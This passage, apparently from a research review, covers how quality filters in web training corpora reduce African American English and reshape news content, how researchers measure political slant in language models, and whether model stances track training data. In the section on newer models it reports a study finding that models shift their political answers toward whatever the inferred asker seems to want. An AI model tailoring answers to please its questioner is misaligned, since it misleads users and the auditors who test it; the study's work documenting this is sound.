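However, the blocklist only partly explains why African American English is rare in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect classifier and estimated that it made up 0.07% of documents with the blocklist and 0.11% without it. Most of the shortage must therefore have come from the other filters or from the crawl itself.

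### How a classifier learns "quality"

Blocklists and simple rules cannot tell a good article from a dull advertisement, so developers also train classifiers to score pages for quality. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 (2020) was an influential early example. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from the company's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They used 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and a collection called OpenWebText as examples of high quality, and another 240 million from a random sample of Common Crawl as the contrast.

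The classifier learns a weight for each word and pair of words, which is positive if the phrase is more typical of the high-quality examples. It adds up the weights on a new page to get a sum, s, and turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A page with a sum of 2 scores 0.88. If a few informal phrases lower the sum by 3, the score drops to 0.27, even if the page is just as accurate and useful.

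"Quality" therefore means resemblance to the chosen examples, many of which were news. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in popular posts. Nine news organisations, led by the BBC and the Guardian, supplied about 10% of its documents.

Lucy and colleagues tested such classifiers on web pages, keeping only the 10% with the highest scores. A classifier trained on GPT-3's mixture of examples kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, and one trained only on OpenWebText kept 32%, so the share of news roughly tripled. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a fixed cutoff, so the increase in GPT-3's own data may have been different.

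The training examples affected which pages the classifier kept. When trained only on Wikipedia, it kept university research pages at the highest rate, ahead of film and music. Pages by individuals did better overall than pages by organisations, partly because many organisations' pages were short product listings. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because individuals' writing is often less polished. The result shows that a filter can favour news without penalising all personal writing.

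### School newspapers in rich and poor areas

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether their copy of the GPT-3 filter scored writing differently depending on where it came from. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Using school newspapers kept the type of writing roughly constant. They matched the schools to public data on their areas and compared the average scores of 968 schools in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed.

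| Difference between schools | Change in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County is fully rural instead of fully urban | −6.9 |
| Share of adults with a degree is 10 points higher | +0.6 |
| Home values are twice as high | +1.0 |
| School has twice as many students | +0.6 |
| School is public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Articles from a school in a fully urban county would score about 11 points higher on average than those from a school in a fully rural county if the urban county's home values were four times as high and its share of graduates were 40 points higher.

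All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter could have a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison between schools did not control for topic, so rural students may have scored lower partly because of what they wrote about. Gururangan and colleagues also did not measure dialect, so the lower rural scores are only indirect evidence that the filter disfavours regional language.

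The politics of each area were also hard to separate from its geography. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 vote to their analysis, a 10-point increase in that share was associated with a 1.1-point drop in quality score, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. The researchers thought wealth and geography were more plausible causes than the politics of the students' parents, and left the vote out of their main analysis.

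The filter did not screen out unreliable journalism either. Articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated unreliable scored about as high as those from reliable ones, so a propaganda site that imitates a newspaper's style could pass.

### Newer classifiers keep fewer news reports

More recent filters learn from other examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings. The classifier for DCLM, another large English corpus, gives higher scores to text that resembles a collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

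In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and topic and measured how each classifier changed the proportions.

| Share of the corpus | Before | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Essays, editorials and other non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
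| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Politics, in any format | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

Both classifiers reduced the share of news reports, so the tripling that Lucy and colleagues found does not apply to these filters. Newspapers' overall share may not have fallen, however, because the non-fiction category includes their editorials and long features, which are the pieces most likely to argue for a political position. The DCLM classifier increased the share of comment sections, where people tend to write informally, so not all newer filters make a corpus more formal.

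### How much African American English is left

Deas and colleagues searched 12 open English corpora for African American English, which they call African American Language. It made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb with an educational classifier, which seems to have cut the dialect's share by a factor of about 30. The FineWeb figure comes from a sample, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap.

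The dialect classifier is a bigger source of doubt. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares could be even lower than the reported ones, unless the classifier also missed many texts that were in the dialect.

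The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts that contained features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and the rest included posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. The annotators judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than would be expected by chance.

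Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts in both varieties, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English. This is the most direct test of recent filters on dialect. But for African American English, the researchers chose texts that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect. In C4, fewer than a third of such texts contained any of its features, so some of the filters may simply have been rejecting spam.

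A second experiment avoided this problem by using dialect text from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural speech above both tweets and song lyrics, so most did not rank everyday African American English lowest. But such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may therefore affect the dialect's share of a corpus more than the filters do.

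### What filtering gains and what it costs

Developers filter text for quality because it usually raises test scores. Wettig and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens and tested them on nine sets of questions. The average score was 51.6% with basic cleaning, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 55.1% with DCLM's. But perplexity on held-out text got worse, rising from 12.1 with basic cleaning to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 14.0 with DCLM's.

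The best filter depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on academic questions and DCLM on common-sense ones, and its developers used a mixture of the two. If no test contains dialect, a developer who picks filters by test scores will not notice when a filter makes the model worse for dialect speakers.

Filtering also helps in languages with less text. In German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus beat one pass over a larger, looser one. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two quality classifiers, and the stricter one, which scored educational value, produced the more accurate model. That classifier was trained on ratings from a language model prompted with FineWeb-Edu's English instructions and an Arabic translation of them, so its standard of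 quality came from an English-language project.

Mohri and colleagues trained models repeatedly on their 670-million-token sample and on the five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and enough training did best on the unfiltered text, even though the test texts were themselves filtered or synthetic. The German experiment does not contradict this, because it used only one pass over the looser corpus.

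For a very large crawl, though, training without a filter becomes the best choice only with far more computation than is feasible. Mohri and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations for a pool of 240 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over FineWeb with a trillion-parameter model takes about 9 × 10^25, or roughly 11,000 times less. A team working on a small language has much less text, so it might reach that point with less computation, but it also tends to have less computing power.

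Corpus builders can also set a separate cutoff for each kind of text. Wettig and colleagues decided how much of each topic and format they wanted, then kept the best-scoring pages within each. This raised the FineWeb-Edu average from 54.2% to 56.2%. A corpus builder could similarly set quotas for dialects, so that dialect pages would be ranked only against one another. That would require a dialect classifier much more reliable than the one used on C4. It also would not stop reward models, which score answers during post-training, from giving the dialect lower scores.

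## How political slant in a model is measured

Researchers measure a model's political slant by asking it political questions and scoring the answers. They mostly use the Political Compass, voting-advice questionnaires, opinion surveys and ratings of free text.

### Four instruments

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. It does not publish the weight given to each answer, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered the weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen propositions affect the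 economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither.

Voting-advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, ask voters about current policy proposals and show them which parties gave similar answers. Researchers put the same questions to a model and measure how closely its answers match each party's. Because the comparison is with real parties, the result depends less on a questionnaire designer's idea of left and right.

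Researchers can use opinion surveys to compare a model's answers with the public's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early example, compared nine models with US survey respondents. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer yes to a question, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. The model is 10 points from the Democrats and 40 from the Republicans, so it is closer to the Democrats on that question. For questions with several ordered answers, researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make the two sets of answers match. The final score is often the share of questions on which the model is closer to one party.

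To measure slant in free text, researchers ask the model to write something a user might want, such as an essay or a blog post, about a political issue. A person or a second model then rates each text as for, against or neutral on that issue. The share of texts in favour minus the share against gives a score from −1 to 1.

### From one statement to a score

In 2023 Smartvote asked Swiss parliamentary candidates whether the country should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave this and 66 other questions to language models and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. A model's agreement with a party is:

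agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² / 100²)

Suppose the model answers "rather yes" on the minimum wage. If every member of a hypothetical party said yes, the difference is 25, its square is 625, and the agreement is about 94. If every member said no, the difference is 75 and the agreement is about 44. If the members split evenly between yes and no, the agreement is about 69. Averaging over all 67 questions gives the model's overall agreement with each party. If this average falls steadily from the left-wing parties to the right-wing ones, the model has a left slant.

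The way refusals are coded can distort this score. Barmettler codes a missing answer as 50, which gives an agreement of 75 with any united party, whether it was united on yes or on no. A model that refused often would therefore seem to agree fairly well with every party. Barmettler excludes models that refused more than a quarter of the questions.

Measured slant also depends on the choice of baseline. Every model tested in *Large Means Left* (2025) agreed more with Germany's left-leaning parties than with its right-leaning ones. By the same measure, the distribution of seats in the German parliament leaned right by more than Llama 3 70B leaned left in English.

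### Answers change with the wording

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass test to language models. Ten of those studies told the models to pick one of the test's four answers. To see how this instruction affected the results, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2, the propositions and the four options without requiring a choice.

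Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers was only 76%, from a version of Mistral 7B. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. Adding an instruction to choose worked well on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on GPT-4, even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job.

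Röttger and colleagues then took two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and reworded the opening question in ten ways. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. This gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral to 14. Both models' exact positions shifted with the wording but always stayed on the libertarian left.

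In the last experiment, the two models wrote opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that had to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement whatever the subject. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions were towards the right. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people use them and limiting claims about a model's politics to the setting of the test.

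In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer order and other features. A program that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social one. To cancel out the effect of option order, the researchers averaged scores across original and reversed orders. The language of the questions often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but on average the larger models still scored on the libertarian left.

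Because the score is an average, a model that chooses at random, or by the position of the options, ends up at the centre. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored close to the centre, but its answers pointed left only half the time, as random answers would, compared with about 70% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter version. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a model is moderate or that it did not respond to the content of the questions.

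*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This is a reasonable defence of using the test to find which way a model leans, but a model's exact position on the compass means little if it was measured with only one wording.

### Keeping only stable answers

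In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, which appeared in the same month as *Spinning Arrow*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) proposed discarding unstable answers. They collected 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and wrote several variants of each. If the statement is "The state should raise fuel taxes", a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the negation is "The state should not raise fuel taxes", and the opposite is "The state should lower fuel taxes". A model with a real stance should give the same answer to the paraphrase as to the original, and the reverse answer to the other two.

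The researchers also swapped the order of the answer labels and collected 30 answers to every prompt to check that one side had a clear majority. They counted a stance only if it passed all of these tests.

For comparison, six students answered a sample of the same statements. Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as the students on paraphrases, scoring 0.89 to their 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. On negated statements, where a perfect score is −1, the students scored −0.69 and the best models only −0.36. The two smallest models did no better than random guessing on negations and opposites.

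The remaining stances were closer to those of left-leaning parties. A tendency to agree with statements could have produced this result, because left and centre parties had agreed with more of them than right-wing parties had. Ceron and colleagues therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and found that the models leaned left in both. They consider the lean reliable only for models with at least 20 billion parameters.

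The lean also varied by subject. The larger models' answers favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law-and-order policies, which the right usually promotes. Their answers showed no clear lean on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases on particular issues but not a consistent worldview.

This method gives more trustworthy results than running a questionnaire once, but the answers it discards still matter because people who ask a chatbot about migration get a reply even if a paraphrase of the question would have reversed it. Ceron and colleagues tested all the statements in English translation, so their results do not show how stable the answers would be in Polish or Hungarian.

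### Realistic writing requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, followed the earlier advice to test models the way people use them. They took 212 issues and 3,916 templates from real chatbot conversations in which users asked for help writing about politics. The templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue, keep the users' spelling mistakes. Combining each template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts.

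Eight models from late 2024 each responded five times to every prompt in a subset of 636,000. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also rated every response, including its own, on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". Its ratings were sometimes off by one point, but it almost never rated a text in favour as one against.

When the prompt was neutral, each model took one stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. It was usually neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and usually for or against on the other 111. Some of the one-sided stances are hardly controversial, such as opposition to domestic violence. But the models also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans.

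A model's stance on a single issue isn't enough to establish a political slant, so Röttger and colleagues compared models with voters on 20 issues, using answers from US visitors to iSideWith, a political quiz site. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20. The average gap between models and voters was about 0.3 for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans. However, a model can be closer to one party without sharing that party's view. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

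*IssueBench* is the most realistic of these tests, but its prompts are all in English, and its voter comparison covers only 20 issues and relies on people who chose to take an online quiz. The researchers cannot tell why the models lean as they do. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without intending to favour a party.

These scores don't predict unequal errors in a content filter well. Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to adopt political personas, which moved its economic score from −2.7 to −7.4 as a Marxist and to +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Giving political personas to models classifying hate speech changed the results much less.

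### Newer models

Most tests published in 2026 still find that newer models lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play, seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but its difference from zero was not statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with real votes in parliament and placed the models on the left or in the centre.

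Barmettler's results depended on the test. On the Smartvote questionnaire, all 66 models were to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then gave some of the newest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Eight models gave usable answers, and five agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower.

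Barmettler suggests that models may favour progressive principles but become cautious about specific laws. Left-wing parties more often recommended voting for change, so a model that tends to vote no will look less left-wing. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and whether a proposal was progressive or conservative made little difference.

Other explanations are possible. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two, which accounts for part of the drop in agreement. The models may also have memorized the results, since GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote 47 times out of 48. Barmettler argues that memorization would not explain the shift between parties. But if the winning side usually matched the centre parties' advice, a model that had memorized the results would also look centrist. Models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their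 release, though there were few such votes.

The measured slant can depend even more on who is asking than on the type of question. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Political Compass and two sets of US survey questions. All six leaned left on all three. The researchers then repeated the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, adding one sentence about who was asking.

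| Who is asking | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Describing the asker as an academic researcher changed the result by no more than five points. When asked what answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left lean is partly an attempt to please an imagined researcher. A model's guess about what an asker wants may not be what caused its answer, but the table alone shows that results from one default prompt cannot predict the answers a conservative user will see.

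### Where left and right do not fit

These instruments mostly come from the US and Europe, and their division of politics into left and right may not fit other countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. In the US, people's social views predict their economic views fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54. The median correlation across 96 countries was 0.01, so in a typical country, knowing someone's view of abortion barely helps predict their view of taxes. Scoring a model from such a country on a single left-right line would combine social and economic opinions that are largely unrelated among its people.

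The Political Compass avoids this problem by keeping two axes, but it can still miss what people disagree about. Iraq is less divided than most countries on social issues but among the more divided on commitment to democracy and the role of religion in government. In 24 of 41 sub-Saharan African countries, the sharpest division was over distrust of elites, though Ibrahim and colleagues call the African results suggestive because the surveys there covered fewer subjects. Outsiders may also misjudge which issue divides a country most. Religion in government was not the sharpest division in any Middle Eastern country they measured.

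Separatism is not among their five dimensions, and it can cut across left and right, as in Catalonia, which has separatist parties on both sides. A model trained mostly on separatist newspapers might score zero on a left-right test and still favour one side of the region's main dispute. An auditor of a Pashto model trained on US-funded broadcasters would want to know how it writes about the Taliban, which questions about market regulation would not reveal. A voting-advice questionnaire would not help where there are no competing parties to supply the answers.

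For *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), Nadeem, Dras and Naseem adapted the Political Compass to Pakistan and translated it into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The 13 models they tested mostly leaned liberal and left, but their answers varied by language. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted test may still miss Islamic jurisprudence and tribal governance.

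Research on models adapted to Urdu treats distance from the political centre as the amount of bias, and reports that these models were less biased because they scored closer to the centre. This is risky because a model can also score near the centre by answering at random, as Gemma 3 1B did. Some of the Urdu models were small, and random answers would have brought them to the centre too.

### Why base models are hard to test

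Nearly all of these results come from post-trained models. To find out whether news text gave a model its slant, researchers could test the base model, meaning the model before post-training. But given a proposition and four options, a base model might continue with another proposition, or with whichever letter most often follows such a list.

Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from any base model they tested. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the letter and position of an option affected models' choices on most survey questions. The preference for certain letters persisted even in large models. Once a researcher averages out these effects, a base model may score near the centre however slanted its training text was.

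Comparisons of a model before and after post-training are hard to interpret. Barmettler cites research in which base models were near the political centre and moved left after instruction tuning, and considers post-training the most likely cause of the lean. But the same pattern could appear if pretraining had created the slant and post-training had only taught the model to answer questions.

Researchers disagree about whether the similar slant across models comes from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues suspect it does, because developers use similar web text. Barmettler draws the opposite conclusion from the similar answers that Chinese and Western models gave in German. Who is right depends partly on how much the training corpora overlap, which commercial developers rarely disclose.

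A fairer test of a base model is to have it continue a political text and then rate the continuation. Two of the 12 studies Röttger and colleagues reviewed, including one by Feng and colleagues, used a classifier to judge free-text answers. Because the opening affects the continuation, researchers should give the same openings to models that differ only in their training data.

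## Whether a model's political stances match its training data

If a model takes its political slant from its training text, its stances should resemble the stances in that text. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from OLMo, a family of mainly English models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with their training text.

Ceron and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* The first version, from September 2025, covered OLMo 2. The 2026 revision covers OLMo 3 and adds two other pretraining corpora, the Pile and RefinedWeb.

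### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

These corpora are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues sampled them. For OLMo 2, they took 299,915 documents from Dolma, the main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from Dolmino, a more strictly filtered collection used late in pretraining. They also took about half a million examples from the two main stages of post-training.

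In the revised version, two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, neutral or right. The prompt listed a document's wording, political positions and omissions as criteria. It gave "death tax" as an example of right-leaning wording and "estate tax" as its left-leaning counterpart, and it defined left and right by the US parties. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was left or right, the document got the non-neutral label. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's was used.

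The researchers tested both models on 2,923 news articles. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees had already scored each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a student had settled their disagreements.

| Classifier | Left-leaning articles found | "Left" labels that were correct | Right-leaning articles found | "Right" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 86% | 73% | 81% |
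| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 87% | 68% | 87% |

Both models missed half of the left-leaning articles but only about 30% of the right-leaning ones. The test set had 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but the ratio would be about 1.2 by Qwen's labels and about 1.4 by Gemma's. If the models make similar mistakes on web pages, their labels understate how far a corpus leans left.

Even so, they found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. In the revised version, the pretraining corpora had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the ratio in the post-training data reached about 6.3. The first version had reported ratios between roughly 3 and 12. Both the data and the classifiers changed between versions, so the lower figures do not mean that OLMo's training text became more balanced. The ratio of 12 also came from only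 2,863 left-leaning and 242 right-leaning examples, out of 193,447 in the instruction-tuning data.

About 94% of the Dolma sample in the first version was neutral. The revision sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, and the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic. Only about 2% fell into a group on government and elections. "Neutral" here therefore mostly means that a document is not about politics, rather than that it covers politics evenly.

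### Which news outlets supply the political text

The first version traced political documents to the websites they came from. The Guardian and HuffPost were the major sources of left-leaning text, and the New York Times and the Washington Post contributed less. Right-leaning text came from more varied sources. Dolma included some from National Review, the Telegraph and the Spectator, but more from the online forum FreeRepublic and the conservative website Townhall.

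Among the 25 largest sources, well-known news outlets accounted for 11% of Dolma's left-leaning documents and 7% of its right-leaning ones. In Dolmino the figures were 14% and 1%, and nearly all the right-leaning text came from blogs. Dolmino's stricter quality filtering might have removed conservative journalism more often than liberal journalism. But Dolmino also draws on different sources from Dolma, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to filtering.

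For the revised version, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 outlets whose articles people had rated. They classified an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles were rated left-leaning than right-leaning, even if most were rated neutral.

| Corpus | From left-leaning outlets | From right-leaning outlets | Left-leaning share of the matched documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 85.9% |
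| Dolma 3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 84.6% |
| Dolmino 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 79.9% |

The imbalance is large, but the list of outlets had 74 on the left and 20 on the right. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79% would have come from left-leaning ones, close to the figure for Dolmino 3. The result therefore depends heavily on which outlets the annotators rated.

These outlets also supplied less than 2% of each corpus, so none of the three corpora is as news-heavy as many corpora for smaller languages. In a corpus made mostly of news, a few outlets could influence the overall political balance far more, and they might lean left or right.

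### From documents to stances

A count of left-leaning documents does not show what they support. Ceron and colleagues therefore had language models label each political document as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policy issues. They then calculated a stance for each issue:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents in support and O is the number opposed. In Dolma, 1,427 documents supported a larger welfare state and 438 opposed it, which gives a stance score of 0.53. The score would be 1 if every document with a view were in favour, and −1 if every one were against.

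The scores below follow from the researchers' counts for OLMo 2's data and the two other corpora.

| Policy issue | Dolma | RefinedWeb | The Pile | OLMo 2 instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
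| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 |

The researchers measured the models' own stances using the voting-advice statements from their earlier work. They then correlated each model's eight stances with those in a dataset. A correlation close to 1 means that the model tends to support and oppose the same things as the texts in the dataset, with a similar pattern of strength. The average correlation was 0.88 in the revised version of the paper and 0.90 in the first.

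### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and do not claim to have shown a cause. The strength of that association is also uncertain, because each correlation comes from only eight points, one per policy issue. The standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

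The way the issues are worded also makes a high correlation likely. The left-wing position is to support the first four issues in the table and oppose the other four. A model that gave the left-wing answer to every issue with equal strength, scoring 1 on the first four and −1 on the rest, would have a correlation of 0.93 with Dolma, even though its scores would not reflect any differences in strength between the issues. The reported correlations could therefore mean little more than that the models and the data both lean left.

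A stricter test would reverse the signs of the scores on the last four issues, so that a positive score always meant a left-wing stance. The correlation would then show whether the model leans furthest left on the same issues as its training text.

The corpora are also too similar to one another. The average correlation between the stances of any two pretraining corpora was 0.96, and between RefinedWeb and the Pile it was 0.997. If a model has a correlation of r₁ with its own corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of r₂ with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must lie within these limits:

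r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With r₁ at 0.88 and r₂ at 0.96, the limits are 0.71 and 0.98. The model would therefore match a corpus it was not trained on at least moderately well, and possibly better than it matched its own. This makes a close match poor evidence that a model learned its stances from one particular corpus. To test whether it did, researchers would need corpora with different political stances, such as one from a government's newspapers and another from the opposition's.

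Finally, language models did the labelling. When the researchers compared two of them with human annotators, Qwen3.6-27B averaged 77% precision and 88% recall, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 78% and 84%. Both did worst on law and order, with 69% precision. The test used 200 documents per issue, and only 8 to 40 of them took any given side.

Random labelling errors would mostly add noise to the scores, but errors in a consistent direction could make the corpora look more alike than they are. For example, if the labelling model tends to label any fond description of a forest as support for environmental regulation, every corpus would seem to favour regulation more than it does. If the model under test makes the same association, its answers would match the mislabelled data for reasons unrelated to what the documents argued.

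### Tests with more questions

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases instead of eight broad issues. Political scientists had already surveyed Americans about these cases. One case was about whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the Covid pandemic. The Court ruled that they could not, and 77% of Republicans agreed, compared with 29% of Democrats.

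Xu and colleagues asked eight models about each case 30 times, using six wordings, and recorded how often each model supported the Court's decision. They then searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords for the case. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1, strongly against the decision, to 5, strongly in favour. The researchers also rated 80 of these documents by hand, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with Llama's.

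The stances of two OLMo models correlated at 0.63 and 0.57 with those in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. These correlations are lower than Ceron and colleagues' but are based on four times as many data points. The 95% interval for 0.63 is about 0.36 to 0.80. Most of the models' stances did not correlate significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. A shared left lean is therefore a less likely explanation here than it was for the eight policy issues, because left-leaning answers should also have resembled those of Democrats.

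Xu and colleagues also tested whether one correlation was significantly higher than another. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, the nearest public substitute for its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats. An ordinary significance test would wrongly assume that these correlations are independent, though both involve the same model and the same 32 cases. The researchers therefore used the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly RedPajama and the Democrats correlate with each other. The difference was not significant, so it does not show that this model resembled its data more than it resembled Democratic voters. OLMo and GPT-4o matched three of the corpora significantly more closely than they matched people.

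The result for GPT-4o raises the same problem as the similar corpora above. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data, yet the model's stances correlated with those in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. So did the stances of Gemma, whose training data is also unknown. But the stances of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with those in the corpora closest to its own training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that its non-English training text contained different political views. If they are right, an audit of only the English part of a multilingual corpus could miss much of what shaped the model.

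Llama 3 70B judged the documents and was also one of the models tested. The same tendencies might affect how it classifies a document about abortion and how it answers a question on the subject, which could make it appear to match any corpus more closely than it does.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the older corpus C4. Language models played people with different politics and rated documents on 15 political topics. The paper then used equivalence tests, which check whether a lean is small enough to count as none. These tests are useful for large corpora, where an ordinary test can find even a trivial imbalance statistically significant. C4 leaned clearly left on social topics such as abortion and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones.

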